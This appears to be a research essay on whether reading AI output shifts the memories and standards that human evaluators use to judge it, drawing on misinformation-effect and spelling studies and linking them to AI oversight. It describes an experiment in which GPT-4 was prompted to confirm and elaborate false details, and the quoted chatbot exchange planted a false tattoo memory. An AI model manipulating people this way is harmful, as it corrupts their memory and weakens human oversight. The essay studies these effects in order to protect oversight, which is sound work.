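# Whether exposure to AI output changes the knowledge human evaluators judge it by

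## What human evaluators compare AI output with

Human evaluators judge whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable, either to train or test the system or to use what it produced. They often compare the output with something in their own heads, such as a memory of a document, what they know about the world, or a sense of what good work looks like. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the misinformation effect, in which later reading can distort memory of an earlier event or text. Evaluators read a great deal of AI output, most of it fluent and some of it wrong, so it would matter if that reading changed the knowledge they judge by.

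Suppose an analyst at an insurance company checks AI summaries of branch reports. On Tuesday she reads a report in which claims rose by 11%, then passes a summary that says 14% without noticing the difference. On Friday she checks a longer summary of the whole quarter, which repeats the 14%. She could easily open the branch report, but she has forty summaries to get through and will do so only if something looks wrong. She therefore compares the summary with what she remembers, and she will open the report if she remembers 11% but not if she remembers 14%.

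An evaluator's reference knowledge is whatever she compares the AI output with. Drift is a lasting change in that knowledge caused by the output she has been judging. Forgetting is less of a worry than misremembering, because an evaluator who can't remember a figure may well look it up, while one who remembers the wrong figure has no reason to.

### Why people still do the checking

AI developers commonly train large language models on human feedback. People rate or rank answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that some lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

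People also decide how good the finished models are. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, human judges compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the benchmark's makers tried to automate this step. They tuned an AI judge until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate on older models, then had it judge the work of two newer ones. Human judges accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the AI judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. One GPT-5.5 picture looked fine because an image generator had made it, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover this.

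Safety researchers face a harder version of the problem, which they call scalable oversight, in which people must verify the work of a model more capable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that people most want AI's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is still reliable there.

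People also review AI output as part of their ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a primary safeguard, and that chatbot companies tell their customers to double-check answers, which makes nearly every user an evaluator. They also warn of a loop in which oversight gets worse, developers train the next model on the overseers' feedback, and that model is worse as a result.

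### Three kinds of reference knowledge

Evaluators sometimes check AI output against their memory of a particular source. The analyst does this with the 11% figure, and a nurse does it when she relies on her memory of a consultation to sign off the AI's notes on it. The analyst can go back to the source, but the nurse can't unless someone recorded the conversation.

Evaluators also check output against general knowledge. If a summary gives 2011 as the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the analyst can object without having read the report. An evaluator typically can't name where she learned such a fact, but many other things she knows support it. Experiments would have to show whether that support makes general knowledge harder to change than a single figure from a single report.

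The remaining kind of knowledge is the evaluator's standards of quality, or sense of what a good answer looks like. Judges for the Remote Labor Index ask whether a paying client would accept the work. They can't look this up, so they need some idea of what clients accept. Evaluators can also base their standards on the wrong features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people judge errors by language models, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. AI systems can produce all of these whether or not the content is right. We can't tell from this finding whether the evaluators already had these habits or picked them up while evaluating AI output.

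In some settings, reference knowledge may contribute most of what makes a verdict good. An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had raised hopes for human oversight, because people who talked a question through with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions the people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, so careful cross-examination was apparently not what had helped. People could have achieved part of the gain simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and the model's answer otherwise. On that reading, the human contributed facts the model lacked, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. Drift would also shrink it, by making what the human knows more like what the model puts out.

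### From a wrong output to a missed error

The hypothesis has several steps. An evaluator reads a wrong output and fails to reject it. Her stored knowledge then changes, or a different part of it now comes to mind first. The change persists, and some time later she misses an error that she would once have caught. Each step needs its own evidence, because a solid result about one step provides very little evidence about the next.

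Human evaluators are almost certainly exposed to errors in AI output, since their job is to check for them. How often they see errors also matters, but better models don't necessarily solve the problem, because people monitor an automated aid less once it has proved reliable. As models improve, an evaluator may therefore see fewer errors but accept a larger share of them.

In the study of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed the system's output with errors planted in it. They rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Letting an error pass does not necessarily mean adopting it, however. The experts had also rated the videos themselves, and they mostly kept their own ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

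Rejecting an error may not fully protect evaluators from its influence. In the continued influence effect, people keep relying on information after they have learned and accepted that it is false. If this happens to evaluators, even errors they caught could affect the knowledge they use to judge later output.

The 14% might replace the 11% in the analyst's memory. Or she might retain both figures but recall 14% faster because she read it more recently and more often. She might also remember both but forget which one came from the AI, which psychologists call a failure of source monitoring. On Friday all three would look the same, but they differ in how easily they can be corrected. If the original figure is merely hard to recall, a glance at the report should bring it back quickly, whereas if it is gone, she has to learn it again. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision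 support*, uses similar reasoning about doctors' diagnostic knowledge. Disuse commonly weakens retrieval more than storage, so a doctor who has lost access to a pattern should relearn it faster than one who never learned it. Applying this reasoning to wrong information rather than disuse is an inference and could be mistaken.

Measuring how long the effects of exposure to AI output last is tedious, and it is easy to assume they persist without testing. A wrong figure that an evaluator remembers for ten minutes after reading it is a problem only within a session. Evaluators work for weeks or months, so tests of whether an effect lasts that long need to cover a similar period.

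Changed knowledge harms an evaluation only when the evaluator relies on it, so the analyst is fairly safe if she has the report open beside the summary. The later error also has to fit the changed memory. If Friday's summary had put the rise at 30%, she would have noticed the error whether she remembered 11% or 14%. A changed memory of one figure therefore hides only errors that repeat or resemble the earlier one. This is still a real risk when the same model writes many summaries, because it may repeat a mistake. A changed standard of quality would affect far more evaluations, since an evaluator applies it to everything she reads.

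### What drift is easily confused with

Deference means accepting the AI's answer in a particular case, regardless of what one knows. The analyst might clearly remember 11% and still approve the 14% in the AI's summary because she supposes the AI had a corrected version of the report. If she were asked what the report said without the summary in front of her, she would answer 11%. Deference is common and can be large. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. A drop measured while people can see the advice is not evidence that their knowledge changed.

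Most current worry about overseers is that they will lose skill through lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that people lose vigilance, critical thinking and expertise they no longer exercise. The evidence is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp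 of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, which was not a significant difference. The uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

Neither study provides much evidence about drift. A detection rate can't distinguish a doctor who looks less carefully from one who has learned to miss what the AI misses. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged news items as real or fake over a month. They did 21% better on average with an AI's help, but their unaided accuracy on items they had never seen was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The study had no comparison group, so the cause of this decline is also uncertain. Because the items were new, the test could not detect changes in memory of particular facts.

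People can lose a skill while using an AI that is never wrong, but such an AI cannot cause drift by giving them false facts. Trattner expects an always-right assistant to teach its users less than one they know to be fallible, because they stop checking the evidence. Loss of skill should therefore appear as a general decline across new cases, while drift about facts should appear as specific mistakes on the points the AI got wrong, in the same direction as its errors.

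Medical educators use the term "mis-skilling", which Greengrass credits to Berzin and Topol, for something close to drift. It means acquiring a distorted competence by uncritically absorbing wrong or biased AI output. *AI In Dental Education* lists among its forms the repetition of AI errors in a student's independent reasoning, which is what drift should look like. Greengrass's example, clinicians who abandoned a correct first judgement after bad AI advice, falls short of the definition. It shows deference, unless a later check found that the judgement had stayed changed.

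To an evaluator, learning from AI output may feel exactly like drift. Suppose the analyst had misread the report and the AI had it right. Seeing the AI's figure would then correct her memory. The same month-long news study builds on earlier findings that conversations with AI durably reduce false beliefs. The mechanism might be the same in both cases, with only the truth of the output determining whether the change helps or harms. Anyone can check a figure by opening the report, but if raters come to prefer the cadence of AI prose, it is harder to tell whether their judgment of writing has improved or worsened. Researchers would need a standard from outside the raters, such as what clients accept or what experts who have read little AI text prefer.

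### What a decisive test needs

A test of drift in evaluators' knowledge has to measure what they know before exposure, include wrong outputs, and test them again after a delay, without the AI. The first measurement shows whether they already held a belief before they saw the AI's output. The wrong outputs give them something false to absorb. The delay helps distinguish a lasting change from a brief after-effect of reading, and removing the AI's answer from the screen keeps researchers from mistaking deference for belief.

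*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) already provides much of the design, in a protocol for measuring what people retain from checking claims with an AI. Participants take a baseline test, practice under randomly assigned conditions, and take another test without the AI some 7 to 14 days later. The paper warns that an assistant that is always correct can't reveal how people handle a fallible one, and that a one-week test doesn't establish effects over months. But the protocol measures skills, so its final test uses only new claims, to keep out memory of claims that people saw earlier. A study of drift has to measure that memory, so its final test must return to the same facts.

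It also needs facts for comparison, since people forget things and guess wrongly with no AI involved. The natural arrangement is to randomise which facts the AI gets wrong for which person. Then, among the facts people knew at the start:

drift = P(gives the AI's wrong answer | saw it) − P(gives that same answer | did not see it)

In a hypothetical example, 20% of people who read "14%" later report 14%, compared with 4% of people who never read it. Drift accounts for the 16-point difference. The same comparison would measure learning if it used facts that the AI got right and that people had wrong at the start.

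The baseline test is itself practice, and recalling the 11% figure on Monday may protect the memory of it, so some participants or some facts should skip that test at random. Participants can also defer to the AI when it is no longer present. They may remember that the AI's figure was 14%, trust it, and write it down. The experimenters should therefore ask what the report said, and then where the participant remembers the figure from. To test whether changed memories affect later evaluations, they would then give participants new summaries, some containing the old error, and count how many of those errors participants miss.

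In everyday evaluation, errors can go uncorrected, a condition that experiments on learning tend to leave out. Trattner's theory of verification assumes that a correct explanation follows every claim, and the paper excludes daily work with an assistant whose errors go unnoticed. The analyst's work falls outside that theory because nobody told her on Tuesday that the figure was wrong.

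## Misleading details and memory for documents and events

The insurance analyst read a report, then a summary with one wrong figure, and days later had to rely on her memory. Participants in a standard psychology experiment do much the same. Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues developed the experiment in the 1970s to study eyewitnesses, and psychologists have since run hundreds of versions of it. They broadly agree that misleading details change what people report, but have argued for forty years over whether those details also damage the original memory. If the original memory survives, a little prompting might help an evaluator recall the right figure without returning to the source.

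### The three-stage experiment

The best-known version is in *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). Participants watched slides of a traffic accident in which a red Datsun stopped at a yield sign, then answered questions about the slides. Some were asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign. Others got a question that didn't mention the wrong sign. Finally, everyone chose between the two signs, and the misled participants picked the right one less often.

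The misleading question was about the other car, so people could answer it without thinking about the sign. Errors in AI summaries can appear in the same way, as a minor detail in a sentence whose main point is correct.

The effect is often large. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled experiments of this kind, mainly to find out whether warnings help. Without a warning, people were right about 74.7% of the original details when they had not been misled and 51.5% when they had. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a much bigger meta-analysis of 480 studies from 1975 to 2025 with 59,079 participants, reports an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations. Individual effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.83, so misinformation must have very little effect in some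 set-ups. The review suggests that this may be a "constellation of related phenomena" and not one effect. An average over such a mixture is a poor guide to any particular case, including AI summaries.

According to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a history of the field, people accept misinformation more readily when it arrives long after the event, perhaps because they have forgotten too much to notice the discrepancy. Repetition also increased acceptance in a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza. After watching a film of a burglary, participants who encountered false details about it three times were more likely to adopt them than those who encountered them once.

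Both conditions can easily occur in evaluation work. An analyst who reads the summary three days after the report is probably easier to mislead than one who reads it straight after. The analyst also sees the 14% a second time in the quarterly summary.

Noticing a false detail may improve people's memory of the original. In *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna showed participants slides of a murder scene, each followed by a short narrative with one false detail. When participants noticed that a narrative disagreed with its slide, they remembered the slide better than if they had seen no false detail. If evaluators respond the same way, catching an error should strengthen their memory of the source, and the main danger is the errors they miss.

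### Does the false detail replace the original?

By the early 1980s there were two main explanations of the effect. On one view, called destructive updating, the stop sign overwrites the yield sign in memory. On the other, called coexistence, the yield sign is still in memory, but the newer detail keeps people from recalling it. Both explanations assume that misinformation affects the original memory.

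McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading postevent information and memory for events*, argued that misleading details might not change the original memory. Some participants never take in the original detail, or forget it before the test, and so report the suggested one. Others remember both versions but defer to the experimenter's because they trust it more than their own.

McCloskey and Zaragoza used slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office. Suppose he uses a hammer, and some participants later read that it was a screwdriver. Suppose also that 40 out of every 100 people remember the hammer at the test. In a group that wasn't misled, the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver and half of them guess right, so the group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

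In a hypothetical group of 100 people who have read about the screwdriver, the same number, 40, remember the hammer. Of the 60 who don't, 30 believe the text and choose the screwdriver, while the other 30 guess and 15 of them are right. This group scores 40 + 15 = 55%. Misinformation has lowered the score by 15 points, even though nobody has lost a memory. If 10 of the 40 who remember the hammer also defer to the text, the score falls to 45%, still without any loss of memory.

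McCloskey and Zaragoza addressed this problem by removing the screwdriver from the test. Participants who had seen a hammer and read about a screwdriver now chose between a hammer and a wrench. Those who had adopted the screwdriver could no longer pick it, so they had to guess, like everyone else who had forgotten the hammer. Those who wanted to defer to the text had no option that matched it. Misled participants should therefore do worse only if the misinformation impaired some of their memories of the hammer. The comparison below uses the same made-up numbers for both tests.

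| What happens among 100 people | Correct: hammer or screwdriver | Correct: hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody misleads them; 40 remember the hammer | 70% | 70% |
| The text misleads them; 30 who had forgotten the hammer adopt the screwdriver | 55% | 70% |
| As above, and 10 who remember the hammer defer to the text | 45% | 70% |
| The text makes 10 of the 40 lose the hammer and adopt the screwdriver; the other 60 guess | 60% | 65% |

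Across six experiments with the modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference in test performance between details people had been misled about and details they hadn't. They concluded that there was no evidence that misinformation impairs memory.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar replied the same year in *The Fate of Memory* (1985) that the modified test was too insensitive to support this conclusion. People who lose the memory still guess correctly half the time, so the score falls by only half the loss. In the last row of the table, 10 people forget the hammer but five of them choose it by luck, so the score falls by only five points. An experimenter would need roughly 1,400 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%. The studies in the fifty-year meta-analysis average only about 120 participants each.

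Loftus and colleagues also described a more sensitive test, in which participants divided 100 points among four tools. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and the others 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. In an unpublished thesis, Benzing found that misled participants did worse on this test even in its modified form, which left out the suggested item, though the difference was much smaller than when that item was included. Loftus and colleagues accepted that a good part of the usual effect came from people who had never taken in the original detail.

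It is harder to say how much of the effect comes from deference. In one of their 1978 experiments, Loftus, Miller and Burns tried to identify participants who were just going along with the text, and could clearly classify only 12% of the misled group that way. This figure is best treated as a minimum, since people who defer may not make it obvious. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, returned to the question using a car accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. They found the usual effect with a two-choice test and a smaller one with four options and betting, so deference seems to explain some of the effect but not all of it.

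The best evidence on the modified test comes from *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994), which pooled 44 comparisons. Only 14 were individually significant, but the combined effect was clear, with people getting 71.7% of the misled details right and 75.8% of the others. Even McCloskey and Zaragoza's own six experiments lean in this direction, as scores for misled details were 5 to 7 points lower in four of them and 2 and 4 points higher in the other two.

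People who can't use the memory still guess right half the time, so a gap of 4.1 points suggests that misinformation kept about 8 people in 100 from using a memory they would otherwise have had. Even that may be too high for adults. The five largest of the 44 gaps, between 12 and 18 points, all come from studies of children. Without them, the average gap is 2.6 points, or about 5 people in 100. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to evaluators, who are adults, although leaving out the largest results would lower any average.

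The same five comparisons also make it hard to tell whether the damage grows with time. Across the whole collection, the average gap was 7.4 points when the memory test came at least a day after the event and 2.6 points when everything happened in one session. But all five of the large gaps in children came from delayed tests, and without them the average for delayed tests falls to 2.8. Payne and colleagues also warned that studies with long and short delays differed in other ways.

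A memory might also change without being lost. In experiments that Loftus and colleagues describe, participants saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. They then picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 shades, and misled participants tended to choose blue or a bluish green. McCloskey and Zaragoza could reply that people remembered both colours and settled on a compromise. Loftus and colleagues doubted this because participants were very sure of the shade they chose.

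Figures vary continuously, as colours do, so the analyst could conceivably end up remembering 12% or 13%. Experiments on colour don't establish that this happens with numbers. If it does, a study of drift that counted only people who gave the AI's exact figure would miss it. The analyst might also miss the error, because 14% looks less wrong to someone who remembers 13%.

The misinformation effect may also depend on which version people see first. In their last experiment, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading version before the original, and the effect disappeared on a two-choice test. They took this as support for the idea that later information blocks or overwrites earlier information, and as evidence against the idea that the effect occurs only because the misinformation is more active in memory. They cautioned that the change of order might explain the result in some other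 way. One experiment on a traffic sign is weak evidence that evaluators could protect themselves by reading the AI's summary before the source, and Blank and Launay cite an older study as a rare exception in which misinformation had an effect even though it came first.

Loftus and colleagues conceded that we might never fully know whether the original memory survives, because people can sincerely report the wrong detail while an untouched memory could still exist out of reach. They suggested studying what people report, and when, rather than trying to settle what is stored. A memory that an evaluator can never retrieve is no more use to her than one she has lost, so the practical question is whether anything can bring it back.

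### Warnings after exposure

If misinformation had erased the original memory, warning people afterwards could not restore it. Blank and Launay collected 25 studies, with 155 effect sizes, in which experimenters warned participants just before the memory test that what they had read after the event contained, or might contain, errors. Some of these studies also had an unwarned group for direct comparison.

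The warnings worked better than many researchers had expected. People's accuracy on misled details rose from 51.5% to 63.3%. Their accuracy on the other (control) details fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, so the warnings did not simply make people doubt everything. The gap between the two kinds of detail shrank from 23.2 to 8.1 percentage points. Blank and Launay mainly measured the effect of misinformation with odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer on control details with the odds on misled ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that misinformation made no difference. Warnings reduced the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47, or 43% of its original size.

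A warning can raise scores without restoring any memories, so we can't conclude that two thirds of the missing memories came back. In the hammer example, misled participants scored 55% because 30 people who had forgotten the hammer chose the screwdriver. If the experimenter warns them that the text is unreliable and all 30 guess instead, 15 of them pick the hammer, and the group's score rises to 70% although nobody has remembered anything new.

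Blank and Launay recognised this problem. On a two-choice test, people can get the right answer by rejecting the wrong one. A recall test has no options, so someone who rejects the screwdriver must still come up with the hammer. About 40% of the effect sizes for original details came from recall tests, and warnings seemed to help about as much there as on recognition tests. This suggests that some people did retrieve the original detail, though Blank and Launay say they can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

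Higham and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They warned all participants that the narratives contained misinformation. Half the participants also saw the test questions in colour, with red for details that the narratives had got wrong and green for the rest. The colours eliminated the misinformation effect, while the general warning alone did not. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where participants had to recall the answers themselves. Participants who saw the colours even recalled some details better if they had encountered misinformation about them, which would be unlikely if the misinformation had erased their memory of the original details.

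These results make wholesale replacement unlikely. When misinformation leads an adult to give a wrong answer, she usually either never had a usable memory of the original detail or still has one that she could retrieve. In a small number of cases, she may have lost it. According to Higham and colleagues, psychologists have largely given up the overwriting theory in its original form. But in 2013 Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia revived a version of it with experiments in which misinformation seemed to damage memories only if people had just recalled them. Other researchers dispute that interpretation.

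Much therefore depends on how well the analyst read the report. If she took in the 11% on Tuesday, it is probably still in her memory on Friday, and a note that the summary's 14% is doubtful could well bring it to mind. If she skimmed past it, the 14% may be the only figure she learned. In that case no warning will help her remember the report's figure, and she would have to look it up.

The most effective warnings are also the hardest to give, because anyone who can mark the 14% in red already knows it is wrong and could just correct it. Users of AI are more likely to get a general notice that the system makes mistakes. Blank and Launay found that warnings of possible errors did not do significantly worse than more definite ones, but they were comparing different studies, with few results in some categories. Higham and colleagues made a better comparison by assigning people to the two kinds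 of warning in a single experiment. However, everyone in it received the general warning, so we can't tell whether that warning helped on its own.

In three studies, the experimenters went further and explained to participants how and why they had misled them. Blank and Launay detected no remaining misinformation effect after these explanations. The result is promising but comes from very few studies, and a stricter analysis made the advantage over other warnings doubtful. An equivalent for evaluators might be an explanation of the sort of mistakes a particular model makes and where in a summary they tend to appear.

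Warnings may not counteract repeated errors. The 2025 history by Loftus and colleagues cites a 2003 study in which an immediate warning helped when people had encountered misinformation once, but not when they had encountered it several times. In a 2022 study, however, warnings could also reduce the effect of repeated misinformation. The disagreement matters for evaluators because they may encounter a model's error many times before anyone points it out.

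Evaluators have an advantage over most participants in these experiments because they know from the start that the text may be wrong. Higham and colleagues describe warnings before exposure as very effective, probably because people then look out for errors as they read. Loftus and colleagues note in their history that this protection can fade after a long delay. People who know there may be errors can also still miss them, as the experts in the *EduPanel* study did.

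### False memories from chatbots and AI summaries

All the experiments so far used misinformation written by people. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would have a stronger effect. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man as a distraction, and then split them into four groups of 50.

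One group went on without any questioning. A second filled in a written survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to confirm the false details and elaborate on them.

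One participant in the fourth group was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to overlook. The participant later reported seeing one.

Everyone then rated statements about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever somebody leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later. These are the shares of answers about those five details that counted as false memories.

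| What happened after the video | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure is a share of answers, not people, and equals an average of 1.82 false details out of five per participant.

On the same day, the scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey did, so getting the questions from a machine apparently had little effect. GPT-4's comments made the difference by repeating the false detail, adding to it, and telling participants they were right. An earlier study cited by Chan and colleagues found that confirming feedback from human interviewers also increases false memories. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reinforcement than about anything specific to AI.

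The false memories created by the GPT-4 chatbot were just as common after a week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but by then the people who had received no questioning made almost twice as many errors as they had at first. The chatbot group's excess over this group, which is the best estimate of what the chatbot caused, fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. Its excess over the survey group fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6. An effect of 16 points is still substantial after a week without contact with the AI, and it is some of the best evidence that a false detail from an AI can last.

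After a week, participants who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than those who had not been questioned.

The experiment does not settle the old dispute about memory and deference. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot with access to records, so a week later some may have said yes to the tattoo because they remembered what the chatbot had told them and believed it. Chan and colleagues did not warn participants before the second test or ask them where each detail came from, and either step might have separated memory from deference. Many participants may also never have noticed how the robbers arrived, in which case the chatbot gave them a false belief without damaging a true memory. Either outcome could still harm later evaluations, because a person who believes the robbers came by car would not object to a summary with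 the same mistake.

The following year, some of the same researchers ran a study much closer to the analyst's work. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions. Participants read an honest or a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, gives further details. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. Each condition had 36 people. The AI model, GPT-4o, mixed false points with true ones in the misleading conditions. Participants then answered 15 questions on whether particular points had appeared in the article, ten about its real content and five about the misinformation.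 They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories. According to Hedrih, people who read it had slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest conditions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

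This uncertainty matters because the misleading summary is the condition that most resembles checking a summary against its source. As in the analyst's case, people read a document and then an AI's account of it, with no conversation and nobody telling them their answers were right. With 36 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation. The average misinformation effect over fifty years is slightly larger than that, so the study would probably have detected an effect of ordinary size, but it would have missed one half as large about two times in three. A single misleading summary, read soon after the article, probably does not have a large effect on memory but may well have a modest one.

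The conversation may have done more harm because it exposed people to each false point more often or made them think harder about it, but the cause is uncertain. The finding could matter for evaluators who question a model about its answers, as many do when something looks odd.

The two chatbot studies had different results for confidence. In the witness experiment, misled people became more confident in their false memories. In the article study, by Hedrih's account, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they remembered. Lower confidence would be safer for an evaluator, since doubt gives her a reason to check the source.

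The same group also ran an experiment with pictures, which MIT Media Lab summarises, in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images again or AI-altered versions. False recollections were about twice as common among people who saw AI-generated videos made from edited images as among those who saw the originals again. Somebody who checks an edited photograph against her memory of the original may therefore face a similar risk of misremembering it.

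In all three studies, the researchers planted the errors. This let them compare what people remembered with and without each false detail, but the studies don't measure how often an AI would mislead people in ordinary use. The planted errors were also unusually frequent and plausible. In the witness experiment, a fifth of the questions contained one, and the GPT-4 chatbot defended them when people hesitated. A good model makes fewer mistakes, and some of its mistakes are obvious. But people check a reliable system less closely, so one wrong figure in forty summaries could be easier to miss than one of five wrong figures in a single text.

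The article study also tested people immediately, so it can't establish drift. Among the chatbot experiments, only the witness study provides evidence of persistence, and it used a video of an event rather than a document. Neither study asked participants to judge whether the AI's output was correct.

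## How reading errors changes general knowledge and judged truth

The experiments on misleading details tested memory for something people had come across once, often within the hour. A few wrong examples can also do some damage to general knowledge, even though it comes from many encounters over years. Psychologists have found this with both spellings and facts.

### Spelling

Marking spelling is a simple kind of evaluation. A teacher compares each word with the spelling she knows, and reads many misspellings as she does so. By 1929, researchers had noticed signs that seeing misspellings harms people's own spelling, but the main experiments came much later. Dixon (1997) describes them and adds several more in *The effect of exposure to orthographic information on spelling*.

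Brown (1988) dictated a list of words to people, asked them to invent two misspellings for half of the words, and then dictated the list again. Of the words they had spelled correctly the first time, people got 17.8% wrong the second time if they had invented misspellings for them and 7.8% wrong if they had not. The lower figure is how often people ordinarily misspell a word they spelled correctly on an earlier test, so inventing misspellings accounts for the other 10 percentage points. Tiredness or general confusion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the extra errors occurred only in words that people had misspelled on purpose.

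In a second experiment, people only read the misspellings, and this also led them to get words wrong that they had earlier spelled correctly. They made more of these errors when picking the correct spelling from five options than when writing the word out. Picking is closer to an evaluator's work, which is to judge whether something finished is right. But four of the five options were misspelled, so the test itself may have caused some of the errors.

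Brown's third experiment is harder to interpret. People saw no misspelling of a word, one misspelling, the same misspelling three times, or three different misspellings. They rated how close each misspelling was to the real spelling, from 1 (almost identical) to 5 (very different). This time the type of exposure had no significant effect on how they spelled the words afterwards, which Brown attributed to having only six words of each type.

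People's ratings of how far each spelling was from the correct one did change, however. When the same misspelling appeared three times, its average rating fell from 2.31 to 2.13 to 2.04, while three different misspellings of a word were rated 2.28, 2.33 and 2.21. The shift of about a quarter of a point is small, but repetition made the misspelling look more correct even though the task gave people every reason to think of it as wrong. For someone whose job is to judge spellings, that matters as much as whether they can write the word themselves.

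In Jacoby and Hollingshead (1990), participants saw 40 words on a computer screen, half of them misspelled, and either only read them aloud or also copied them by hand or keyboard. On a later dictation test that included 20 extra words, they did worse than usual on words they had seen misspelled and better than usual on words they had seen spelled correctly. Copying a misspelling did no more harm than reading it, even though copying made people better at recognising later which words they had seen. The harm to spelling therefore doesn't seem to depend on remembering having seen the word, and an evaluator could presumably suffer it without noticing.

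Dixon tested how long the effect lasts and whether it also affects good spellers. Forty-eight undergraduates each read 40 difficult words aloud from cards, one every three seconds. Half of the words contained a plausible error, such as "independant" or "rythm". Dixon told the students to speak up whenever they noticed a misspelling, so they were reading much as an evaluator does. Half of the students took a dictation test immediately afterwards, and the other half a week later. The figures below are the shares of words they spelled correctly, averaged over good and poor spellers.

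| Time of test | Words they had read misspelled | Words they had not read | Words they had read spelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 51.4% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| One week later | 51.7% | 57.9% | 66.0% |

Seeing a misspelling once lowered scores by 7.8 points on the same day and 6.2 points after a week. The effect did not differ significantly between the two times, but with 24 students at each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Scores fell by an average of about 5 points for good spellers and about 9 for poor spellers, a difference that could also be due to chance. The averages combine misspellings that students reported with ones they didn't, so we can't tell from them whether catching an error protects the reader.

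After seeing words misspelled on cards, students reproduced the misspelling for 28.7% of the words and made a different mistake for 19.8%. Many people write "independant" without having just read it, so the cards didn't cause all of the reproduced misspellings. Burt and Long, in *Are Word Representations Abstract or Instance-Based?* (2011), call the effect in adults small. According to them, the published version of Dixon's experiment is the only early study of adults to show an increase in the exact misspelling that people had read.

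In Dixon's later experiments, misspellings did harm only if they sounded like the real word, so an error apparently has to be plausible to do harm. The errors that remain in a good model's output tend to be plausible.

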